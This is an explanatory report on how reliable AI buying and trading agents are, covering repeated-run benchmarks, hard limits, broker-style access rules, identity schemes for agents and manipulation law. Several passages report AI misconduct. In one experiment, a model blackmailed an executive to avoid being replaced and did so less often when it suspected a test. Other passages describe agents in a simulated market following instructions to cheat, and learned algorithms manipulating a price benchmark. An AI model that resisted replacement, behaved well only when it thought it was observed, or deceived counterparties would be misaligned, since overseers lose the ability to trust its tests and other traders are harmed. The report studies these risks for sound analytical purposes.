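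A replay of the new code would not have revealed the fault, which was that one server did not have that code. The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

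Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would not have stopped them. ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of the small orders against the original order, and RTS 6 requires a cut-off that disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule, which already required brokers to block erroneous orders.

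A company can make the same mistake with agents. Suppose the manufacturer corrects its agents' instructions at seven plants but misses the eighth, where the old instructions tell the agent to reorder until somebody confirms delivery. A $42,000 limit on each order would not stop any of the repeat orders.

Testing one program also cannot show how several programs behave together. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% per round until one copy cost $23.7 million. Either seller would have needed the other's program to find this loop in advance. The tests in RTS 6 likewise all concern one firm's own systems.

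### Why an agent's runs differ

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. Suppose the buying agent is copying a pressure rating of 40 from the engineers' request, and the model gives "40" a probability of 97% and "25" a probability of 3%. If the software chooses the token at random according to these probabilities, about three orders in a hundred will have the wrong rating.

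Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so here it always writes 40. But if a confusingly worded request makes "25" slightly more likely than "40", it writes the wrong rating every time. A fixed seed keeps the draw but makes it repeatable, so identical probabilities lead to identical choices. Some providers do not let customers set the temperature on their reasoning models.

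The probabilities can also vary slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions affects the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server handles customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

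In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They rewrote parts of the server software so that batch size no longer affected the calculation. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the server ran more slowly.

| Cause of variation | Does temperature zero remove it? | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What else helps |
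|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes | Yes, if the probabilities stay the same | Nothing else needed |
| Rounding that depends on the batch | No | No | Server software built to avoid it |
| Changed instructions or tools | No | No | Freezing and recording each version |
| A model update by the provider | No | No | A fixed model version |
| Different replies from the other firm's agent | No | No | Nothing that the buyer controls |

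Changes to an agent's instructions and tools can look harmless. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent still succeeds when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a database returns its fields in a different order. A manufacturer's buying agent faces this kind of change if a supplier's catalogue starts listing the test pressure before the working pressure, even if nobody at the manufacturer has changed the agent.

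A provider may also update a model without changing its name, which leaves a firm with test results for a model it no longer uses. An investment firm should probably retest after such an update, since ESMA's list of changes includes retraining. But it can do that only if the provider announces the update.

The other firm's agent adds the most variety. If each of eight messages could plausibly take any of three forms, the negotiation has 6,561 possible courses. Fixing the buying agent's random seed does not reduce the variation on the supplier's side, and one new sentence from the supplier changes the input to the buying agent's model.

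### What repeated runs show

If an agent gets each order right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets eight orders in a row right is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent's errors are independent. Suppose the agent is always right about nine kinds of part in ten and always wrong about the tenth. Its average accuracy is still 90%, and if the manufacturer orders the same part eight times, the chance that all eight orders are right is also 90%. This agent is also easier to manage, because the firm can find the parts it gets wrong and give those orders to a person.

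Benchmarks can separate the two cases by running each task many times. They often report whether an agent succeeds at least once, which suits a programmer who can discard the failed attempts. That measure is less suitable for a buying agent, which has already committed the money when it orders the wrong valves. A stricter measure counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds every time, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on consistent performance.

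*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. In a typical task, a simulated customer asks for a refund or a booking change, and the agent has to question the customer, follow company policy and update the records. Programs then check the database, and the run fails if the agent changed the wrong record, missed a change or made an extra one.

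| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If all tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent, Opus 5 would have completed about 0.03% of the tasks 20 times in a row. It actually did so for 47.5% of them, which means its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. On the tasks it did not always complete, it succeeded in about 36% of runs. Qwen's failures were much more scattered. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so for more than three quarters of the tasks, a firm could not have known from one successful test whether the next attempt would work.

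Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between runs. That customer is also cooperative, while a supplier's agent bargains for a higher price, so agents could do worse in a negotiation. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after valid actions. A buying agent's confirmation that it has placed an order therefore does not show that it ordered the right thing.

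*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in 2024 GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but only 25% in all eight attempts. Opus 5 had a similar average, but its success rate fell much less when it had to succeed in all 20 attempts. The models were tested on different tasks, so this is only weak evidence that agents have become more consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues are less optimistic. They evaluated 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measure. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, they score the consistency of its results as

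(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. The overall measure also includes whether the agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources in each run. A buying agent that finds the right valves by a different search each time would lose points. The manufacturer might not care about the different searches, but an auditor who has to reconstruct what the agent did probably would.

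### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the manufacturer tests its agent on 300 realistic orders and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. In general, after *n* tests without a failure,

upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*.

A rate of 1% would mean 100 bad deals in 10,000. The manufacturer would need about 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 deals has a 26% chance of appearing in 300 tests.

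Even these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real orders. If the 300 tests are 15 different orders repeated 20 times each, they reveal little about other kinds of order. An agent that handles all 15 correctly could still have trouble with up to about 18% of the other kinds. Tests need both repetition, to reveal random mistakes, and variety, to reveal systematic ones.

The same limits apply to a trading algorithm in market conditions that are new to it. But once the algorithm has passed a particular case, it will pass that case again until somebody changes its code or its surroundings, whereas an agent may fail a case it passed the day before. Engineers can therefore build up a set of solved cases for the algorithm.

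Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them. In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 handled a company's email and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced by another model. The researchers asked it to first consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This is a correlation, but Anthropic later found more direct evidence in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, some kinds of harmful behaviour became more common.

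Blackmail is very different from ordering valves, and nobody has shown that a purchasing agent is more careful about pressure ratings when it suspects a test. The risk that an agent behaves better in tests seems greater for conduct that a model has learned to avoid when observed, such as deceiving a supplier. A manufacturer can make its tests harder to recognise by using old purchase requests with their original typing errors and missing details. It can also have the agent draft orders alongside a human buyer for a few months and compare their orders, without sending the agent's drafts to suppliers. The requests are then real, but the agent's negotiation with suppliers isn't tested.

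### Fixed checks around a variable model

A firm may not need to predict everything its agent will do if ordinary code can stop the worst actions. RTS 6 combines this approach with testing. ESMA uses "hard block" for a limit that traders cannot override and "soft block" for a warning that they can dismiss. A hard block must also stop traders from splitting a forbidden order into smaller permitted ones. A buying agent could likewise get around a $42,000 limit by splitting a $60,000 purchase in two, so the check should add up its orders to each supplier.

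*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, April 2026) proposes doing such checks with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. An AI system called Aristotle translates the rule into Lean before trading begins. When an agent proposes a trade, the software tries to prove that the trade satisfies all the rules, and blocks it if the proof fails.

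Variation in the model that proposes the trade does not affect this check. Rashie argues that the check is also fast enough for live trading, citing an average of 5 microseconds in Amazon's tests of a different system that uses Lean. Speed hardly matters in a deal for valves, but proof could be useful to a firm with dozens of interacting rules.

The main weak point, as Rashie acknowledges, is the translation from English, especially if an attacker can influence it. "Spend no more than $42,000 with one supplier" could refer to an order, a month or a year, and the proof can be correct for one meaning when the compliance officer meant another. Rashie also claims that the system gives regulators proof that erroneous orders cannot reach the market. As with a payment mandate, that holds only for errors that the rules exclude. A rule that compared the valves' rating with the engineers' request would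 catch the 25-bar order, but a few lines of ordinary code could make that comparison too.

Published designs for trading agents mostly lack even simple versions of these checks. In their September 2026 audit, Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs and found no paper that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Four of the seven code releases had no loss or position limits outside the model and also lacked a component that the paper or documentation had described. In one of them, the missing component was the agent responsible for managing risk. A company that buys a purchasing agent should therefore test whether the agent's limits work and not rely on the vendor's description.

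The ratings involve judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model repeat the assessment, 53% of its ratings differed from the human experts'. Commercial firms have gaps too. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI models.

Rules for trading algorithms do not guarantee good controls either. After a flash crash in Nordic shares in 2022, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed the checks that investment firms run before sending orders. Most firms had built these checks into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust. An exchange can add a second layer of protection, but it may act too late. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the price-based pause that US exchanges apply to shares in large companies did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline.

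### Whether variation protects the market

Random variation can also help by keeping agents from all making the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 manufacturers' agents use the same model and read the same confusing catalogue entry, which the model misreads 10% of the time. If each agent samples its output independently, about 100 will order the wrong valve (nearly always between 80 and 120). If all the agents use the same fixed seed and receive identical text, either all 1,000 get it wrong or none do. The average over many such entries is the same, but suppliers can handle about 100 returned orders each time more easily than 1,000 at once.

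A firm can use this variation to check an order before placing it. It runs the agent twice on the same request and compares the drafts, and a person decides when they disagree. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, both are right 81% of the time, exactly one is wrong 18% of the time, and both are wrong 1% of the time. The method catches few systematic mistakes, because an agent that always misreads a particular drawing will make the same mistake in both drafts.

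Protection for the market has the same limit. Drawing separately averages out the random part of the agents' decisions but leaves the correlation between models that reason similarly. If a faulty update raises the chance of a misreading from 10% to 90%, about 900 of the 1,000 agents will be wrong even if they draw separately. When a model is nearly certain, its decisions hardly vary between draws, so drawing separately helps little. All three models that Wang and Saxena tested sold their entire position after reading one fake headline, and did the same after reading the fake press release that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

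Firms can choose where to allow variation. If agents reorder on slightly different days or ask suppliers for quotes in a different sequence, they are less likely to act at the same time, and this variation doesn't cause any manufacturer to receive the wrong part. The pressure rating should not vary, so ordinary code can copy it from the engineers' request into the purchase order.

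## Who may connect, and on whose behalf

A manufacturer can put checks on its own buying agent, but it doesn't control the supplier's agent and may not know who runs it. An exchange reduces this problem by dealing only with member firms, which are responsible for every order they send, including their clients' orders.

### Members, brokers and clients

In the United States, only a registered broker or dealer can be a member of a stock exchange. A pension fund's order for 500 shares therefore carries its broker's identifier. If the order breaks a rule, the exchange and the regulator turn to the broker, which then has to take the matter up with the fund.

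The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes how some brokers were lending clients their identifiers and letting orders go straight to the exchange, which saved time.

| Arrangement | Route of the order | Who can stop a bad order before it reaches the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Direct market access | Through the broker's trading system | The broker |
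| Sponsored access with filters | Past the broker's trading system, sometimes through an outside technology firm | Whoever controls the filters |
| Unfiltered or "naked" access | Past the broker's trading system, with no filters | Only the client |

Some brokers relied only on a client's assurance that it had its own controls. They were still legally responsible for the client's trades but might not know about them. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20 each, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

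The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital later broke. It ended naked access by requiring brokers to check every order before it reaches the exchange.

### What the broker has to check

The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers credit, mistakes, permission and monitoring:

- The broker sets a credit limit for each client and rejects any order that would exceed it. Unfilled orders count towards the limit, because a fast program can build up a huge position before the first trades appear in the records.
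- It rejects orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The SEC's example is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000.
- It blocks trades in securities that the client may not trade, and keeps unauthorised people off the system.
- Its surveillance staff receive a report of each trade immediately.

A broker may split a client's limit among exchanges. With a $1 million limit and five exchanges, it could allow $200,000 on each. If the client uses only $50,000 on one of them, the broker can't add the other $150,000 to the limit on another, because its systems are separate and it has to count every limit as fully used.

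The broker has to control these checks itself. It can buy the software, but not from the client or the client's affiliates. It can delegate some of the regulatory checks to a client that is also a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but it can't delegate the credit limits. The broker remains responsible for any checks it delegates. Its chief executive also has to certify every year that the controls comply. Several firms asked the SEC to give the exchanges some of this work. The SEC welcomed extra checks by exchanges but kept the main duty with brokers.

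A limit can still fail if staff raise it too easily. The SEC (2014) settled such a case with the bank Morgan Stanley. A trader at a small broker, Rochdale Securities, had a customer's order for 1,625 Apple shares and entered it as 1,625,000. He planned to keep the profit if the price rose and to call the order a typing error if it fell. Rochdale's daily limit at Morgan Stanley was $200 million. As the orders came in, Morgan Stanley's trading desk raised the limit to $500 million and then to $750 million without finding out why Rochdale needed the increases. The orders reached about $525 million, and Apple's price fell.

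Rochdale lost $5.3 million and later closed, the trader went to prison, and Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty. The investors who had sold the Apple shares did not have to pursue anybody for their money.

The EU's 2014 markets directive, MiFID II, has similar rules for "direct electronic access", which covers direct market access and sponsored access. The investment firm must assess whether each client is suitable, set trading and credit limits, monitor the client's trading and sign a written agreement that leaves the firm responsible. The directive bans access without these controls. A client that passes its access on to its own clients must vet them to at least the same standard.

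### How an agent joins agent commerce

An agent needs less to start trading with other agents than an algorithm needs to trade on an exchange. It needs an endpoint, which is a web address where other software can reach it, and a way to pay or receive money. Some merchants also ask for a credential, but no member firm has to take responsibility for the agent.

Building the software has also become easy. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding tool to build a system that connects to three exchanges and trades on prediction markets without supervision. A purchasing agent that searches catalogues and pays by card is probably simpler to build.

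Before a valve maker ships $40,000 of goods on credit, it usually checks the customer's company registration and payment history. But each supplier does this separately, so if twelve suppliers each allow the manufacturer $40,000 of credit, it can owe $480,000 without any of them seeing the total. A broker at least adds up everything a client does through it, although a client with five brokers can also exceed a sensible total.

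### Four ways to identify an agent

As of late 2026, several schemes are meant to prove who an agent is or what it may do. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* is for merchants that want to tell shopping agents from hostile bots. It lists what a merchant needs to know: whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific user whose identity somebody has checked, and whether that user gave it valid instructions for the purchase.

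Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol relies on digital signatures. The agent signs its web request with a private key. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant's software reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks the signature against it with the agent's public key. The check fails if anyone changed the signed text in transit. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* adds that merchants compare the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents.

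The request also states what the agent intends to do, such as buy a particular product, and can include data about the customer and the payment. But the agent's signature proves only that the agent made the statement. To prove what the user wanted, the merchant needs something the user approved.

In AP2, the buyer signs a mandate that contains the agent's spending limits. Mastercard's Agent Pay puts limits on the payment itself. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* describes Mastercard's "agentic tokens" as a way for agents to start payments within defined boundaries. In card payments, a token replaces the card number, so the agent never holds the real one.

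ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone register an agent without approval. The wallet that owns the agent need not belong to a known company. Each agent receives a number on the blockchain and a link to a file that describes it. Separate registries hold feedback from clients and the results of independent checks. The draft does not cover payments, and it warns that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation.

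| Scheme | Whom it identifies | What authority it proves | Who pays if the agent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved, and sometimes its customer | That the agent claims to be acting for the customer | Existing card rules decide |
| Agent Pay | The card account behind the token, and the agent using it | That the payment is within the token's limits | Existing card rules decide |
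| AP2 mandate | Whoever signed the mandate | That the purchase is within the signed limits | Existing payment rules decide, with the mandate as evidence |
| ERC-8004 | The wallet that owns the agent's entry | None for a specific purchase | The standard has no rule |
| Exchange order, for comparison | The broker, which knows its client | That the order passed the broker's checks | The client, and the broker if the client can't |

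The last column is the weakest part of all four schemes, because buyers rarely get a refund under card rules when their own agent gets a purchase wrong. Mandates and signatures make it easier to establish what happened, but they don't commit anyone to covering the loss.

Company purchases raise a further problem because the supplier can verify a clerk's signature but can't see the clerk's spending limit. Suppose the manufacturer's clerk may spend up to $10,000 but signs a mandate for $42,000. Courts in England and the United States often hold a company to such a deal if the company made the clerk appear to have the authority. The manufacturer would then owe the full price and could only discipline the clerk. A credential for companies would therefore have to show who the signer is and what the signer may commit the company to.

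The bank that issues a payment card resembles a broker in that it checks each payment against the account's limit before approving it. With stablecoins, an agent can spend everything the wallet holds unless the wallet's software adds a similar check.

### Agents that trade through a broker

Exchanges and agent commerce now differ less clearly, because ordinary investors' agents can reach the stock market through a broker. On 27 May, the US broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own agents to a separate trading account, where an agent can use only the money its owner deposits there. Customers get a notice of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that customers are responsible for all trades, including those the agent makes without asking. In September,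 the firm began offering its own agents, which run on a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

The Next Web questions whether autonomous trades for small investors satisfy the market access rule and a separate rule on human supervision. The market access rule seems easier to satisfy. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirm that it covers every order, whether a person types it or a program generates it. The supervision rule is harder to satisfy. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in January that agents may act beyond their intended authority, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). Robinhood's own risk notice says that agents' trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". As a safeguard,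 customers approve each trade by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, though they can presumably switch this setting off.

The broker also checks each client's orders separately. Rochdale's $525 million of Apple orders broke a limit because they came from one firm. If a million customers' agents each bought $525 of Apple shares after reading the same article, the total would be the same, but every order would pass. The rule was a response to a single client's runaway program and does not require a broker to look for many clients' agents acting together.

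Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit that the customer sets. The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* lists recurring supply orders for small businesses among the intended uses. In a dispute, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did. That could help establish who made the mistake, but it does not commit Robinhood to refunding the customer.

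### Principals who want different things

Knowing who an agent works for matters more when agents deal between companies than on an exchange, because the principal's character affects the deal. A pension fund that buys 500 shares on an exchange doesn't need to know whether the seller was a retired teacher or a hedge fund.

| How principals differ | What an exchange does about it | What it means for the valve order |
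|---|---|---|
| Goals | Treats every order at $50.03 alike, whatever the reason for it | The supplier may favour a buyer that is likely to reorder |
| Skill | Fills an inexperienced buyer's order at the best price in the book | The better negotiator gets the better price |
| Money | Relies on brokers' limits and clearing-house margin | The supplier has to judge whether the buyer can pay |
| Law | Applies one rulebook to all members | The firms may be in countries with different contract law |
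| Honesty | Monitors trading and can expel a member | Each firm has to detect cheating for itself |

Differences in law can cause trouble even between honest firms. If a German supplier offers valves at $40 until Friday, German law normally requires it to keep the offer open until then. An English supplier can usually withdraw the same offer on Wednesday, unless the buyer has accepted it or paid to keep it open. A buying agent that compares the two offers on Monday and plans to decide on Thursday may wrongly treat both as open until then.

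### Dishonest owners in a simulated market

Wang and colleagues built a simulated second-hand market to test what happens when some principals become impatient or dishonest. They set up three markets of 100 agents. All the agents in a market ran on the same model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent traded for 30 simulated days on behalf of an invented owner who had goods to sell, something to buy and price limits.

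The researchers then copied each market and switched the same 20 agents to one of five models for another seven days, while the other 80 continued as before. In each run, the 20 received ordinary instructions, either alone, with sales targets and deadlines, or with orders to cheat other traders out of money. Three markets, five models and three sets of instructions made 45 runs.

They counted six kinds of failure. The totals below add up all attempts by the 20 agents in each run, including those the platform blocked.

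| Failure | Attempts under ordinary instructions | Attempts under instructions to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating an item's condition | 9 | 1,056 |
| Listing an item the seller does not have | 34 | 233 |
| Promising one item to several buyers | 71 | 116 |
| Confirming a deal before inspection or delivery | 188 | 284 |
| Exposing personal details or moving a deal off the platform | 1,011 | 2,056 |
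| Claiming a reputation that the records do not support | 26 | 37 |

Deadlines caused harm even without dishonest intent. With deadlines, the number of deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, but attempts to promise one item to several buyers also rose, from 71 to 107. The share of the tested agents' completed purchases affected by a seller's false listing or double promise rose from 14% to 19%. A purchasing manager who sets an agent a tight deadline could cause similar problems without realising it.

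Some models followed instructions to cheat much more than others. The share of sellers' deals that went through with a missing or misdescribed item rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, from 19.7% to 41.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini's share also changed little, but this doesn't show that it was honest, because it tried to list 22 items it did not have under both sets of instructions.

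A model that refuses to cheat does part of a broker's job by stopping a bad order before anyone else sees it. But a dishonest principal can choose a more obedient model. Two of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have published weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them without their developers' supervision.

The most encouraging result is that inspection by buyers could remove most of the reward for cheating. Instructions to cheat raised average simulated earnings from $20 to $33 per agent a week. The researchers then recalculated earnings, assuming that any buyer who inspected a missing or misdescribed item would refuse it, and got $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to cheat.

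That calculation assumes that an inspection always reveals the problem, but a weak casting is harder to detect than a scratched phone. The earnings figures also leave out the money sellers made by selling one item more than once. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Even so, the large effect of inspection suggests that a buyer that tests the valves before paying can deal more safely with suppliers it knows little about.

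### Stronger models and better deals

A firm with a less skilled agent can lose money even if everybody is honest. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025), models bargained with each other over consumer products. Users got significantly different deals depending on which model represented them, and stronger models generally did better. Some agents also spent more than the buyer's budget or sold below the seller's cost.

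Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap with real goods. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. People represented by the stronger of two models got better terms, and those with the weaker model mostly did not notice. The participants were colleagues trading small household items, so the sums and incentives were unlike those in a supply chain.

In the valve negotiation described earlier, the two sides' limits of $36 and $44 leave $8 per valve to divide. A buyer's agent that secures 70% of that pays $38.40 per valve. One that secures 30% pays $41.60, which is $3,200 more on an order of 1,000 valves. If the buyer places that order every month, the weaker agent costs it an extra $38,400 a year.

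This is partly an old problem, since large companies have always employed better negotiators. Agents could even narrow the gap in negotiating skill, because a small manufacturer can rent a model for far less than a skilled buyer's salary. But this helps only if the manufacturer can afford a good model and knows it needs one. That need is hard to recognize when other firms' prices are private.

Bargaining only moves money from one firm to another, so it leaves the two no poorer overall, but it can still make a chain of firms more fragile. A foundry whose weak agent keeps giving up margin has less cash to absorb a customer's missed payment, and it may pass more of the loss to its own suppliers. In the simulated supply chains described earlier, giving only one firm a stronger model often raised the chain's total costs.

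### Whether variety makes the market safer

Buyers with different goals are less likely to all leave a supplier at once. Suppose the false report of cracking castings from the earlier example reaches 1,000 buyers, of which 600 make high-pressure pumps and 400 make garden irrigation equipment. The pump makers have a reason to leave immediately. The irrigation firms use the castings at low pressure, so they can wait for test results. If they do, the foundry keeps 400 customers and has time to disprove the report. Exchanges also rely on differing goals, as when a patient investor buys from one who has to sell.

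This helps only if the agents act on their owners' circumstances. If all 1,000 run on the same model, and it treats any report of cracks as a reason to change supplier, the irrigation firms leave too. The hydrologist who built the trading platform worries about this in the CNA commentary, where he argues that thousands of people are independently building agents on a few similar models, while authorities such as the Bank of England mainly watch regulated firms. He wants AI companies to disclose how much their models trade, and regulators to register every autonomous trading system, however small.

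His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. He gives second-hand figures for how many traders on a prediction market are bots, but none for how similarly they trade. People who build their own systems may also choose different data, rules and limits, as he did. His point about visibility is stronger. A regulator can survey banks, but it has no list of people running agents at home, and nobody has a list of companies with buying agents. AI companies could count some of these agents, but not those that run on published models on private computers.

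Other differences between principals help much less. Dishonest principals can cheat honest ones, and differences in law and custom make it harder to agree on what counts as cheating. Members of an exchange share a rulebook and can lose their membership for breaking it. But a supplier whose agent sells the same valves to two buyers may lose one customer without the next one hearing about it.

Agent commerce could copy the broker's role to filter out bad actors and still admit firms with different goals. A bank or purchasing platform could sponsor agents, set a total limit for each company, and pay suppliers if an agent exceeded its authority. Suppliers would then have to assess a few sponsors instead of thousands of agents. A sponsor with its own money at risk would also have a reason to ask why a limit needs raising, but that may not be enough, since Morgan Stanley had the same reason. The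 main drawback is that sponsors might charge small and new firms more or turn them away, when those firms gain most from a market anyone can join.

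## Market manipulation law and deception between negotiating agents

A broker or sponsor can check who is trading and how much, but a trader that passes those checks can still deceive other traders. On exchanges, manipulation law covers false signals that reach the whole market. When a supplier's agent lies to a buyer's agent, the general law of contract and fraud applies.

### How spoofing works

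Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them. Suppose a trader wants to buy 500 shares below the going price.

| Step | What the trader does | Highest offer to buy | Lowest offer to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Places a real order to buy 500 shares at $50.00 | $50.02 | $50.04 |
| 2 | Places orders to sell 10,000 shares at $50.05, planning to cancel them | $50.00 | $50.03 |
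| 3 | Buys 500 shares at $50.00 from an algorithm that expects a further fall | $49.99 | $50.03 |
| 4 | Cancels the orders to sell 10,000 shares | $50.02 | $50.04 |
| 5 | Sells the 500 shares at $50.02 | $50.02 | $50.04 |

At step 2, other algorithms detect far more shares for sale than anyone wants to buy, so they withdraw their offers at $50.02. The price recovers once the large orders disappear. The trader makes $10 at the expense of whoever sold at step 3, and a program can repeat the cycle thousands of times a day.

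### The offence in the United States and Europe

Congress banned spoofing on US futures and swaps markets in 2010, in section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act. The offence has three elements:

- The conduct takes place on a registered entity, such as a futures exchange, or under its rules.
- The trader makes a bid or an offer.
- When placing it, the trader intends to cancel it before execution.

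For a criminal conviction, prosecutors also have to prove that the trader acted knowingly. In *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the CFTC, the US futures regulator, declined to require that the trader meant to manipulate the price. It had explained in its 2011 proposal that recklessness is not enough to violate the spoofing rule, and that a single order can violate it. The proposal also excluded requests for quotes because nobody can execute them, so even on a regulated market, the rule does not cover the messages that most resemble a valve negotiation.

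Cancelling an order is usually legal. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* reports that an appeals court distinguished spoofing from fill-or-kill orders, which lapse unless somebody fills them at once. A trader who places such an order wants it to trade if conditions are right.

That court was ruling on Michael Coscia, the first person a jury convicted under the ban. Over about ten weeks in 2011, his programs placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one cycle in copper futures. A program offered to sell five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market, and placed large buy orders at rising prices up to $3.2750. Once the five contracts had sold, it did the reverse, offering to buy five at $3.2750 and placing orders to sell 184. When its small order filled, it cancelled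 the large ones. The cycle took about two thirds of a second and, at 25,000 pounds of copper per contract, earned $62.50. Coscia made $1.4 million by repeating such cycles tens of thousands of times.

His defence was that the large orders were real, since anyone could have traded against them. The prosecution used several kinds of evidence to prove that he intended to cancel them:

- The programmer who built the software testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy".
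- The software cancelled large orders after a set time (usually some milliseconds), when somebody filled part of one, or when the small order had filled completely.
- On a second exchange, about 52% of his small orders traded, but only 0.5% of his large ones.
- His average order was about 16 times the size of his average filled order. For other traders the ratio was between 0.91 and 2.64.

A high cancellation rate alone would have proved little, because ordinary high-frequency traders also cancel most of their orders. The contrast between Coscia's large and small orders was much harder to explain innocently, and the programmer's testimony showed what the orders were for. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence.

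The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 relies more on an order's effect than on the trader's intent. Article 12 covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Regulators do not have to prove that the trader planned to cancel them. A trader can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. For criminal cases, the companion EU directive requires countries to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

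### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

Coscia told a programmer what he wanted, but a program trained by reinforcement learning can arrive at a manipulative tactic without anyone asking for one. It tries different actions, receives a score for each result, and repeats the actions that scored well.

*How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes simulations of benchmark manipulation. The benchmark, a published figure that contracts use as their price, was the average price of all trades, weighted by volume. Suppose an algorithm has a contract to sell 100,000 shares at today's average. Other traders exchange 40,000 shares at an average of $50. The algorithm buys 10,000 at an average of $51, which raises the day's average to $50.20. It loses $10,000 when it resells those shares at $50 the next day, but it collects an extra $20,000 on the contract.

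Rauterberg and his colleagues trained algorithms by two different methods, with profit as the only goal, and both methods produced strategies of this kind. In the example, the traders who sold at $51 gained $10,000, so they have no reason to complain. The other party to the contract lost $20,000 and may not have traded that day. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) likewise found that the harm falls on third parties who hold the opposite side of the benchmark.

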